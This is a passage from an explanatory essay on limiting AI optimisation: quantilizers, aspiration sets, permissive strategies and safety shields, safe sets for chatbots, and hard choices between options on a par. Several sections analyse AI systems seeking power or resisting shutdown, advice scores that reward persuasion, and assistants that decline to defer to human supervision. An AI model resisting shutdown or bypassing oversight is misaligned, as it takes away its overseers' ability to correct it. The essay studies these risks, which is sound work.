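To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked recordings of human play by the proxy and trained networks to imitate only the top fraction. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, only the 1 per cent quantilizer in Hopper was clearly better, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true of Hopper but too strong for the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for Pinball, one of those two, so it didn't predict where the method would help. The networks only approximate the ideal quantilizer, and they learned from a limited number of recordings (380 for Pinball).

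### Repeated decisions

The limit applies to a single draw, and a series of draws can exceed it by a large factor. Suppose a trading program buys or sells some shares every minute, and human traders do each half the time. Any single sale is harmless, but 20 in a row would crash the price. Human traders would do this in about one in a million 20-minute periods. If the score favours selling, a 50 per cent quantilizer that decides afresh each minute sells every time. Each sale is twice as likely as with human traders, which is within the limit, but doubling 20 times makes the crash about a million times as likely.

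The program could instead quantilize whole 20-minute plans. The chance of a crash would then be at most 2 in a million, but the program would gain much less from selling. Plans in the top half average about 11.8 sales, compared with 10 for human traders and 20 for the program that decides every minute.

Deciding step by step is safe if the costs of separate decisions add up, as they do when each trade has its own fee. The expected total is then at most 1/q times the base total, however many decisions there are. But a designer has to know that harmless steps can't combine to cause harm, which is difficult when nobody can list the costs.

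### Whether quantilizers seek power

Many researchers worry that an AI system will try to gain power or avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Turner and Tadepalli argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that this tendency isn't limited to maximisers. Their main illustration comes from Pac-Man, where the player runs through a maze and avoids ghosts. Suppose going left leads to a ghost and death, and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple.

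We can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six orders. Death is the best outcome in only two of them, so a maximiser stays alive in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli generalise this result. They call a decision-maker retargetable if rearranging the values can redirect it from one group of outcomes to another. If it can be redirected towards a larger group, most arrangements lead it to that group. Staying alive and gaining resources tend to keep more outcomes within reach, which is what they mean by power.

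By the same count, a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0, and survives half the time in the other four. Across all six orders, it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser. A quantilizer that draws from the top two-thirds of a uniform base distribution, in which all outcomes are equally likely, behaves the same way. Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, as does the version in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

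Taylor's design does not need a uniform distribution, and the choice of distribution makes a big difference. Suppose the base distribution comes from the behaviour of people who accept being told to stop 99 times out of 100. A 10 per cent quantilizer then resists at most 10 per cent of the time, whatever its goal. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against satisficers and uniform draws than against quantilizers that imitate people. Even so, a 10 per cent chance of resisting shutdown would be far too high for a powerful system.

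### The cost in performance

Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, considered satisficers and quantilizers as protection against systems that exploit errors in their score. They concluded that limiting optimisation would probably not be an efficient safety measure, because it restricts a system's planning and execution uniformly. A quantilizer limits optimisation even on tasks where the score is accurate.

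They report no measurements to support this judgement about likely drawbacks. They note that most methods of limiting optimisation had not yet been tested in frontier AI systems. The exception was a method that trains a system only on short-term results, while an overseer rates whether each step looks like part of a sensible plan. *MONA* (2025), which tests that method, lists quantilization among the alternatives and identifies its main shortcoming as the difficulty of assessing what is "good enough".

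The inequality that limits harm also limits performance, because no action, good or bad, can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If one research plan in a million would lead to a cure, a 10 per cent quantilizer picks it at most once in 100,000 attempts. A maximiser with an accurate score would pick it every time. For routine work, where people often do well already, the loss can be small. In the table above, the 10 per cent quantilizer loses only 5 of the 100 available points.

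The case for quantilizers is therefore strongest when the base distribution is reasonably safe and designers know little else about the possible harms. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* shows that, under those conditions, varying q gives the best available trade-offs between the score and the guaranteed limit on expected harm. A common alternative penalises a system for moving away from a safe starting policy, but *MONA* argues that the distance measured has no connection to risk, since a small change in behaviour can be disastrous. Taylor also suggested limiting impact only in a chosen domain, so that a system could optimise more freely elsewhere, but someone would first have to identify the dangerous domain.

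Quantilizers are also difficult to build. The LessWrong forum's entry *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a reply on Forethought's newsletter, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Generating many actions and sampling from the best requires no special training, but a 1 per cent quantilizer built this way needs at least 100 candidates for every decision. Each candidate may be a long plan that the system has to write and score in full.

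Google DeepMind's judgement is convincing for systems that people want because they can find solutions no human would, but less so for routine office or maintenance work, where a typical human solution is good enough and an unusual one may be a warning sign.

### Aiming for a region of acceptable results

A quantilizer still favours actions with high scores. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that has no score to maximise. The group includes Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The user gives the agent a region of acceptable results, called an aspiration set. In one of their examples, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. If o is the number of oranges, a the number of apples and c the total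 cost in euros, the region is

o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10, c ≤ 10.

All results in this region are equally good, so the agent gains nothing by buying an eleventh orange or driving the price down further.

The agent needs a model of its environment that gives the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. The method then works as follows:

1. The agent finds a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities in the aspiration set. By working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates which average totals it can still reach from each situation by mixing these policies.
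2. At each step, it selects one candidate action freely from all those available, along with several others that would pull the averages in different directions.
3. It calculates how to mix these candidates at random so that the expected totals stay inside the region, and it gives the freely selected action as much probability as possible.
4. After acting, it adjusts the region to what has happened. If it has bought four oranges for three euros, it still needs six pieces of fruit for at most seven euros.

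This guarantees only the average. Suppose the agent should end up with ten oranges, but one action leads to 14 and another leads to 6. Choosing each half the time gives ten on average, but the agent never ends up with ten. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the total vary less. A user can also set limits on probabilities directly, for example by requiring that a parcel have at least a 95 per cent chance of arriving and at most a 1 per cent chance of breaking.

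A satisficer is the special case in which the region includes everything above some minimum. Even then, the agent may behave differently from an ordinary satisficer, because the method shifts and shrinks the region during the task. The region's upper limit can then fall below the highest achievable total, which prevents the agent from maximising where an ordinary satisficer still could.

The agent can choose freely in the second step, so safety rules can guide its choice. One proposed rule favours actions that keep the agent's "disordering potential" low. Dima and colleagues use this term for how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it failed or tried to cause disorder. Another rule favours actions close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people. Dima and colleagues recommend that the agent draw an action at random, with safer actions given a higher probability,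 because maximising any of these measures could create new unintended consequences.

The user still has to include the right quantities in the aspiration set. Ten stolen oranges cost nothing, so they satisfy the shopping request. A quantilizer with a base distribution of honest shoppers would rarely steal, but the aspiration set alone does not make theft rare. The rule that favours a default policy would make theft less likely, but unlike a quantilizer, it sets no fixed limit on the probability of theft.

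Dima and colleagues tested the search for reference policies on randomly generated decision trees and found that the number of rounds it takes seems to grow in proportion to the number of quantities. These experiments did not compare the agent's safety with that of a maximiser or a quantilizer. Preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest that an agent could learn its reference policies by trial and error, which would matter for environments too complex to model in full.

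## Computing every safe strategy instead of one

Quantilizers limit probabilities and aspiration sets limit averages, so a single run can still end badly. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves how systems will behave, can guarantee that a system keeps a rule in every run. Usually many strategies would keep the rule, and some formal methods return all of them.

Researchers model the task as a game in which either the system or its environment makes each move. A strategy specifies the system's moves, and it is a winning strategy if the system keeps the rule whatever the environment does. The game needs no probabilities, because a winning strategy must work even against unlikely moves.

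### A robot that must not fall

Suppose a robot that must never fall carries parcels from a depot to a desk. It can use the corridor or a short cut across a landing and down a ramp. The landing is too narrow to turn round on, and the robot falls if the ramp is wet.

| State | Who moves next | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Robot | Depot (waiting), desk, landing |
| Desk | Robot | Depot |
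| Landing | Robot | Ramp |
| Ramp | Environment | Desk if dry, fallen if wet |
| Fallen | Nobody | Fallen |

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, describe how to find the states from which the robot can always keep the rule. They start with every state that doesn't itself break the rule, then remove the dangerous ones until nothing changes. If the system moves next, a state is dangerous when all its moves lead outside the remaining set. If the environment moves next, one such move is enough. In the example:

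1. "Fallen" breaks the rule, which leaves four states.
2. The ramp goes, because it may be wet.
3. The landing goes, because its only exit is the ramp.
4. The depot and the desk stay, because the robot can always move to one of them.

The robot may then make any move that keeps it at the depot or the desk. It can wait, deliver and return freely, and the only move it loses is the one from the depot to the landing. Nothing bad happens on the landing itself, so checking only one step ahead would allow that move.

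This set contains every winning strategy, because a robot that enters the landing may fall whatever it does next. Every strategy in the set also wins, so the robot will follow the rule no matter who chooses, even if the choice is random. In the disk example, by contrast, a random choice could delete the backups.

A limit on resource use can also serve as a rule. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) compares finding the strategy that uses the least of a resource, such as battery charge, with finding one that stays within a set limit. The paper turns the second problem into a game about reaching or avoiding certain states, which a computer can solve in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of moves. The standard way of finding the optimum takes time that grows, in the worst case, with the product of the two numbers. With 10,000 states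 and 50,000 moves, that is roughly 60,000 steps against 500 million. However, the fast method works only if the discount factor is a whole number, so each move counts at most half as much as the one before. Energy used ten moves ahead then counts for less than a thousandth of its amount, although it would drain a real battery by the full amount.

### Goals that can be postponed for ever

The robot could keep its rule by never leaving the depot, so suppose we add that it must eventually deliver its parcel. It could wait once and then deliver, or wait a thousand times and then deliver. A list of permitted moves that includes all these strategies must always permit another wait. A robot that follows the list can therefore wait forever and never deliver, even though each wait was harmless.

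Bernet and colleagues prove that a largest set of permitted moves exists only if the goal amounts to avoiding bad states. With any other kind of goal, some endless run fails without ever leaving the states from which the system could still win. The system can follow that run for any finite time and then switch to a winning strategy. A largest set would have to permit all these strategies, so it would also permit the whole failing run. No list of permitted moves therefore describes the collection of all winning strategies in such a game.

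If the robot counts its waits since the last delivery, a designer can replace "deliver eventually" with "never wait more than five times in a row". That rule has a largest set of permitted moves, but a limit of six would permit more. Bernet and colleagues use this counting method with limits high enough to include everything permitted by winning strategies that look only at the current state. More complex goals need several counters, which can make the game exponentially larger. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead compares strategies by the average number or weight of the moves they block, which gives designers a way to choose when no set is the largest.

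A system with more permitted moves can carry on when one move is temporarily unavailable, and engineers have more room to add requirements later.

### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, avoid fixed limits by attaching conditions to moves. Their strategy templates combine three kinds of condition:

- The system must never make certain moves, such as entering the landing.
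- If the system is in certain states again and again, it must also make at least one of a group of moves again and again. A robot that keeps finding itself at the depot must keep going to the desk, so it can wait for any length of time but not for ever.
- The system must eventually stop making certain moves. A robot might be free to make test runs at first, for example, but have to give them up at some point.

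These conditions set no deadline. A robot that waits ten years before each delivery satisfies them, and an observer could never prove a violation, because the robot might deliver on its next move.

Templates are most useful when something changes. If the group contains two routes to the desk and one becomes unavailable, the robot can take the other without a new computation. When a designer adds a goal, a program computes a template for that goal alone and combines it with the existing ones. Sometimes templates conflict, such as when one requires a move that another rules out. The program then adds a requirement that the system stop visiting the state where the conflict arises, and recomputes the templates.

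Templates leave out some winning strategies. In a variation on one of the paper's examples, the robot can hand parcels to a porter, who either delivers them or sends them back. The robot uses the porter as long as he delivers, and makes the next trip itself whenever he sends a parcel back. This strategy always works, but if the porter always delivers, the robot never makes the trip the template requires.

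Because of such omissions, the method can miss a solution that exists. But in Anand and colleagues' tests on 1,400 games, it found every state from which the system could win. Their program was faster than the leading alternative in more than 90 per cent of cases when it received all the goals at the start. It did especially well when many goals arrived one at a time.

### Shields for learning agents

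*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018) applied safe sets to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Before training starts, a computer works out a "shield" from the safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield checks each action the learner proposes and corrects only those that would risk breaking the rule. It does not require knowledge of the learner's internal workings. In all the paper's tests, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most they learned better.

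The learner must choose from the shield's set. A person can also be the one choosing, as in a wildfire game where an AI system limits the player's moves. A shield enforces only its own rule, however, and the learner still maximises its proxy objective within the set. If the proxy is speed and the rule covers only falls, the robot may race down the corridor and knock people over.

A rule that allows no risk can be too strict. If the ramp is wet on one trip in 1,000, a designer might accept that and limit the probability of a fall instead. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) takes this approach. The limit should cover the robot's whole period of use, because a 1-in-1,000 risk of falling on each trip gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one fall in 1,000 trips.

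### Safe sets for generative AI

A conversation has far more possible states than a robot's route. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose computing safe sets for chatbots anyway, using the AI model's internal representation of the conversation as the state. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless at that moment, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl. The user takes the place of the environment, so the chatbot has to stay safe for every user response its designers consider possible.

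The method measures how close the system will come to failure. Let h(s) be the safety margin in state s, where a negative margin means failure. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Without a human player, the equation has the form used in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026):

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))},

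where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. The safe set contains every state in which V(s) is at least zero.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary queue needs 40 metres to stop if it can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. At 50 metres from the queue, V is 10, because the car can still stop 10 metres short. The driver can safely wait another half second before braking, which uses up those 10 metres. At 30 metres, V is already negative, because the car can no longer avoid a collision.

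A safety filter uses V to supervise another system. It allows an action if the next state is still safe, and otherwise replaces it with one from a fallback policy designed only for safety. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built such a filter, ReGuard, by training a small language model on the consequences of simulated actions.

In ReGuard's driving test, the system steered a simulated car past obstacles using a text description. ReGuard's fallback policy reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached it in 39.5 per cent. A policy with direct access to the simulator's state reached it in 85.2 per cent, so most of ReGuard's failures were not due to working from text.

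In a shopping test, each system had to bring a basket under 50 dollars by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight baskets, and the same small model without the safety training succeeded with five, which is weak evidence of a difference. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven.

ReGuard also advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard stepped in at 62.1 per cent of time steps and raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the share rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard which action was correct, so these results measure only how well it worded the advice. For the reluctant driver, it stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. This helped, but ReGuard's training score depends on what the driver does after reading the advice, and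 Armstrong warned that such scores reward persuasion.

The driving test also showed the limits of simply blocking unsafe actions. A filter that ended the run whenever it detected danger had the lowest failure rate, but the car reached its goal no more often than it did without a filter. In a real car, blocking a steering command can itself cause a crash.

Other work looks for safe sets inside a language model. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, try to identify the prompts and unfinished texts from which harmful output will inevitably follow. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns a safe region of the model's internal states and, when the model leaves it, steers the model back with as small a change as possible. Both methods estimate the boundary of the safe set from data.

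### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only for the model and the rule as written. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that an accurate filter keeps any AI system from entering a state that the system would itself classify as a failure, provided that users behave within the assumed limits. If the system's model does not include the fact that metal sparks in a microwave, a child can still start a fire without contradicting the theorem. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a chatbot may also fail to detect that it has hurt somebody's feelings.

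A cautious designer can add more dangers to the model, but that may shrink the set of safe strategies. Suppose the robot's corridor may be wet too. Going to the desk is then unsafe, so the robot can only wait at the depot. If it must also deliver its parcel, it has no winning strategy.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, work out how accurate the model has to be when an AI system makes decisions such as setting tax rates. They call an action safe if society can still expect at least a chosen level of future welfare after it. Their method restricts an AI system to actions that a separate calculation can verify, using a model of society and ratings from citizens. An action passes if its estimated value is at least

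γω + U + α,

where ω is the required welfare, U is the highest welfare possible in one period, γ is the discount applied to each later period, and α is a margin for error. The less accurate the model, the larger α has to be.

Suppose that welfare in each period lies between 0 and 1 and that γ is 0.9, so that total welfare is at most 10. If society requires at least 5, an action needs an estimated value of 5.5 + α. No action can be worth more than 10, so none passes once α exceeds 4.5.

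The theorem's formula for α includes the model's largest error in any situation, multiplied here by 200. For an event with a 50 per cent chance, this error is roughly the difference between the model's probability and the true one. If the model puts the chance at 53 per cent, α rises by about 200 × 0.03 = 6, which leaves the system with no permitted actions.

The formula is also very cautious. If we lower the required welfare to 0, every action is safe by definition, and the threshold falls to 1 + α. But if the model is wrong by 5 percentage points, α is about 10, and we still can't verify that any action is safe. An empty set may therefore mean only that the proof needs a better model, not that every action is dangerous.

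Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a system with a poor model will eventually refuse to act. They add that society is probably not yet in a destructive state when the system stops. That helps if people can take over in time, but an economy in crisis may get worse while the system does nothing.

ReGuard has the opposite problem. It approved 44 per cent of the driving actions from which its own fallback failed to recover. It rarely refused actions unnecessarily, rejecting only 1 per cent of those from which the best possible fallback could have recovered. These results depended on a fixed rule and a reliable simulator to learn from, which many real tasks lack.

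## Choices where no option is best

A safety shield enforces a rule that a designer can state in advance. Many decisions have no such rule, for example the choice between a job that pays more and one that leaves more free time. A system that gives each job a single score will rank them even if the person choosing finds neither better.

### Parity

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Ruth Chang, a philosopher now at Oxford, argues that such a person need not be missing any information. Her example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to the person eating. They try both and find that neither does. That might mean the two taste equally good, so Chang adds a test, called the small-improvement argument:

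1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. Pie with whipped cream is better than plain pie.
3. Pie with whipped cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. If plain pie and sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet. Pie with cream is better than the pie but not the sorbet, so the two are not equal.

The sorbet is therefore neither better nor worse than the pie, nor equal to it. People can still compare pie with sorbet, since a generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet. So Chang disagrees with some philosophers, who conclude that such options can't be compared, and concludes that there is a fourth relation, parity. When two options are on a par, there is a real difference in value between them, but it doesn't make either one better. Options are typically on a par when they are very different in kind but roughly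 as good overall.

If two options are equal, tossing a coin is a reasonable way to choose. Chang thinks that a coin toss is the wrong response to parity, and that people can commit to an option instead. Someone torn between law and philosophy can put their will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives them a new reason to choose it. They can also drift into law because it is the easiest path, without putting their will behind it. Chang considers both responses rational.

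### How several weightings produce a set

Suppose that four job offers have scores for pay and for free time.

| Job | Pay | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

A value function turns the two scores into one number. If w is the weight on pay, between 0 and 1, then

value = w × pay + (1 − w) × free time.

That makes A worth 2 + 8w, B worth 10 − 8w, C always 5 and D always 4. Any single value of w ranks all four jobs. If we allow every value, the jobs no longer have a single ranking, and we need a rule for which jobs to keep.

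D is easy to reject because C beats it under every weighting. C is harder to reject. A and B average 6 whatever w is, so the better of the two is always worth at least 6, and C never comes top. But no single job beats C under every weighting, because A is worth less than C when w is below 0.375 and B is worth less than C when w is above 0.625.

Decision theorists have a rule for each way of treating C. E-admissibility keeps every option that ranks first under at least one admitted value function, which leaves A and B. Maximality removes an option only if a single other option beats it under all of those functions, which leaves A, B and C. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use both rules to describe people with several value functions in mind. Under either rule, a program can screen a long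 list in batches and end up with the same set as if it had screened the whole list at once.

A designer who uses E-admissibility for a binding set removes the compromise, C, which many people would choose. One argument for removing it is that tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of 6 for pay and 6 for free time, which beats C on both. But the person still ends up with a job that is very good in one way and poor in the other. If we also admit a value function that counts only a job's lower score, C comes top with 5, so E-admissibility keeps it too.

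The result also depends on which weightings the designer allows. If w can only be between 0.4 and 0.6, A and B always beat C, so both rules drop it. If w must be at least 0.6, only A remains. Allowing only the two extremes, pay alone and free time alone, can remove a good option. A fifth job that scored 7 on both would not rank first under either extreme, although it would be the best of the five for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

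Job A also passes Chang's test. If we add half a point to both its scores, the improved job beats A under every weighting but still loses to B when w is below about 0.47. If w were fixed at 0.5, A and B would be equal, and the same half point would make the improved job better than B.

### Forcing a ranking as a form of misalignment

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang expects machines to make more and more decisions in people's place, and proposes that designers build them to recognise hard choices and bring in a person. The person then commits to one of the options, which Chang thinks a machine can't do for them.

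Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that machine learning needs an objective function that reduces success to a single number, which leaves no room for parity. Goodman's main example is fairness. If several definitions of fairness are on a par, only people can commit to one, and an AI system can then apply it.

In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang made the stronger claim that ranking options that are on a par distorts their value, and that acting on such rankings at scale is a form of misalignment. The interviewer objected that the system would then go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared the system to well-meaning parents who steer their child into medicine, a certain marriage and a certain city. None of these choices is bad, but the child ends up living the life the parents had in mind.

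Either option would have been acceptable here, unlike deleting someone's only backups. The harm comes from who made the choice, and from the pattern that forms when one system makes many such choices. An AI careers adviser that ranks the jobs above would recommend A to everyone if w were 0.51, and B to everyone if w were 0.49. A hundred human advisers would probably not all favor the same job. Nobody could justify 0.51 over 0.49 as the correct weight, yet the difference would determine how thousands of people live.

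According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang leads a one-year project to build systems that avoid this, using simplified "toy" models. A recruitment prototype would flag a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee would say which values matter most. Another prototype is an app that takes users through the values at stake in a personal decision and asks what they could commit to. The Faculty's account gives no results.

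The committee's answer would also affect how the algorithm handles later cases. This saves work, but if the system treats one committee's commitment as a general rule, it will rank later candidates whom another committee would have found on a par.

### Wang's two problems

Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, agrees that current AI agents can't handle hard choices but thinks that Chang and Goodman leave too much unexplained. Ordinary software has never recognised hard choices either, and people have used it for decades without complaint. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), he therefore asks what goes wrong inside an optimising agent. He calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. This covers parity, but he doesn't rely on Chang's theory of it.

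These agents can't tell when options are incommensurable, which Wang calls the Identification Problem. Many add up weighted scores, as a self-driving car does when it combines safety, comfort and progress into one total, and such totals can only rank options or tie them. Others compute a Pareto front, which contains every option that can't be improved on one value without a loss on another. The front includes easy choices as well as hard ones. For example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on it, if the cake is better on some minor value. The front may also contain options between which a person is indifferent.

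How evenly an agent's probabilities are spread doesn't show whether one option is best, because a 50/50 split may come from uncertainty or from a tie. Records of people's choices don't show this either. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, the record is the same whether they preferred Lisbon, picked at random, or found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking it over.

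Language models can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that the models predict text rather than weigh options, so they aren't really making the choice. For a system that only has to flag hard choices, that objection matters less than whether its labels are accurate. Wang doubts they would be accurate, because few of the people who label training data can distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

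His alternative is an ensemble, a group of scoring models that weight the same values slightly differently. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard. Three models with w at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would all score A above C but rank A and B differently. Adding half a point to both of A's scores would not remove that difference, but adding two points would.

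Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it. Someone would have to decide which weightings are reasonable, which is itself a value judgement. The ensemble protects against false precision in the weights, but it detects only conflicts between values that its models contain. If none of the models in a disk-cleaning agent included the fact that the backups were the only copies, they would all rank deleting the backups as the best option, and the agent would delete them.

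Once an agent recognizes a hard choice, it faces what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. It could pick at random or fall back on one weighting, but it would still have no preference of its own. People can form one by deliberating. Wang's example, taken from Sartre, is a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. By thinking it through, the student could change his priorities and so, in part, himself. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent change its goals this way, and he isn't sure anyone should build it. An agent that can rewrite its priorities may adopt some that people don't share, and its decisions may become harder to interpret.

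Chang suggests dealing with the Resolution Problem by leaving the choice to a person, but Wang thinks this often won't work. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could cause accidents. Wang expects the same difficulty in automated trading, healthcare and military systems. Recognising hard choices is therefore most useful where decisions are infrequent and there is time to think.

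### Incomplete preferences and supervision

Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing people to rank options can also remove an AI assistant's reason to accept supervision. They use an assistance game, in which a robot tries to give a person what they want but has to learn what that is:

1. The person sends the robot a record of their choices.
2. The robot estimates how much the person values each action and looks for one that improves on the status quo.
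3. The robot carries out the new action, does nothing, or defers to the person, who can allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot is certain that the new action is worth 6 and the status quo 5. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring also yields 6, so the robot loses nothing by deferring. If the person wrongly switches the robot off one time in ten, deferring yields only 5.9 on average, so the robot does better by acting without deferring.

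A robot that is uncertain about a person's values can gain by deferring to that person, even if the person sometimes errs. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8, and the status quo is worth 0. If the robot acts alone, it gets 1 on average. If it defers to a person who knows the true value and decides correctly nine times out of ten, it gets 4.1. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to someone who sometimes errs. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that used a single best estimate of the person's values never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

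Now suppose the person values both pay and free time, and the robot's designers make them choose between jobs A and B on Monday and again on Tuesday. The person has no fixed weighting in mind, so they may lean slightly towards pay the first time and slightly towards free time the second, and pick each job once. A robot that assumes a single value function will treat the inconsistency as a mistake, although the person made none. If the robot is also certain of its estimate, it will never defer to the person.

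The remedy is to let the person answer that neither option is better and have the robot learn several value functions. Preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked are called incomplete. In one demonstration, a program learned two hidden value functions from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep more than one option. With incomplete preferences, no action is better, by the robot's standard of comparison, than deferring to a person who makes no mistakes.

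The word "requires" in the paper's title overstates this result. A robot that is uncertain enough may still defer when people have to rank everything, as in the example with 10 and −8. Incomplete preferences also don't replace uncertainty, because a robot that is certain still has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. The robot also need not take an action just because it isn't dominated. If the person has job A and the robot could switch them to B, neither result dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues say the robot then takes no action, but a designer would have to add that rule.

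Their criticism of current practice doesn't depend on these details. Developers often train language models on comparisons in which people must pick the better of two answers, so when neither is better, the data records a preference that nobody has.

### Whether hard choices are only ignorance

Some philosophers think a complete ranking always exists and that people in hard choices can't see it. Chang replies that people have authority over some facts, such as which dessert tastes better to them right now. If they have tasted both, they have little left to find out. Wang makes a similar point about Sartre's student, who could know exactly what each choice would lead to and still be torn. He notes that most philosophers in the field agree, but he doesn't argue against those who don't.

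The small-improvement argument can't settle this by itself. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person who has one complete ranking but can't tell two options apart when their values differ by 1 or less. Suppose plain pie is worth 5 to this person, sorbet 5.8 and pie with cream 6.5. They can't tell plain pie from sorbet, or sorbet from pie with cream, but they can tell that the cream improves the pie. This person agrees with Chang's first three steps, even though sorbet is better than plain pie in their own ranking.

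Chang allows for a margin of error and suggests a bigger improvement, such as two dollops of cream and some cinnamon. In this example, the improvement is already big enough to notice, but it would have to exceed 2, twice the limit, for the person to be sure to prefer the improved pie to the sorbet. If they still had no preference after an improvement that large, a single blurred ranking with this limit could not explain it. But a defender of hidden rankings can always assume a larger limit, because people may find it harder to compare pie with sorbet than pie with pie.

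The dispute matters to a designer mainly when more information is available. If a trial week in each job would show which is better, the system should suggest the trial before asking the user to commit. If nothing more can be learned in time, returning both jobs is reasonable on either view.

### Losing trades

Economists have long objected that incomplete preferences can lead to a series of losing trades, known as a money pump. Suppose someone has pie with cream. A trader offers sorbet for it, and they accept because they don't consider the sorbet worse. The trader then offers plain pie for the sorbet, and they accept for the same reason. They have lost the cream, although neither trade gave them something they considered worse than what they held. If they pay to get the cream back, the trader can repeat the trades.

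An agent can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. After swapping pie with cream for sorbet, it would turn down plain pie. To do this, it has to keep a record of its earlier choices, and it acts as if it preferred sorbet to plain pie, though it doesn't. Chang mentions the related idea of resolute choice, in which people follow a plan that takes their past decisions into account. Commitment alone doesn't protect them in the same way, because a person can drop a commitment the next moment.

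When a system returns sets, the program can keep a record of past choices and remove any option that is worse than one already given up. This is especially useful when different people make successive choices, because each of them may know only part of the sequence.

Forcing an agent to rank its options protects it only if its weights stay the same. Someone who must always state a preference, but weighs the options differently each time, can lose the cream in the same way. A fixed ranking has the advantage of preventing such losses without any record. But a consistent ranking can still be wrong, and an agent following one might delete the backups every time.

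### The burden of choosing

People often delegate a decision because they don't want to make it. In Chang's account, even choosing a dessert or a toaster can be a hard choice, so a system that flagged every hard choice would be exhausting to use. Its users might soon pick the first option listed, just as users of coding agents approve nearly every permission prompt.

For small choices, such as Lisbon or Barcelona, Wang would let the system pick at random. Chang says that a coin toss is never "intrinsically" permissible in a hard choice, meaning that the relation between the options doesn't justify it. But Chang treats outside reasons, such as saving time, separately, so a coin toss could still be acceptable when a decision isn't worth anyone's attention. The two views may therefore differ less in practice than they seem to.

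Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for asking to their model. In the example with 10 and −8, asking raises the expected value from 1 to 4.1, so it is worthwhile as long as the penalty is below 3.1. But if the robot is certain what the person wants, any penalty makes it act alone, even if the person never makes mistakes. They conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalise the robot for messages. Removing the penalty protects supervision in the model, but it doesn't give people more time to answer.

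People can also make one hard choice in advance instead of thousands later. Wang describes a study of how far donated livers should travel in the United States. Sharing livers more widely gives very sick patients a more equal chance, but it lengthens transport and raises the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, discarded those that were worse than another on every count, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The chosen rule then ranks patients moments after a liver becomes available, so doctors don't have to weigh fairness against distance each time.

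## Image labelling with AI shortlists
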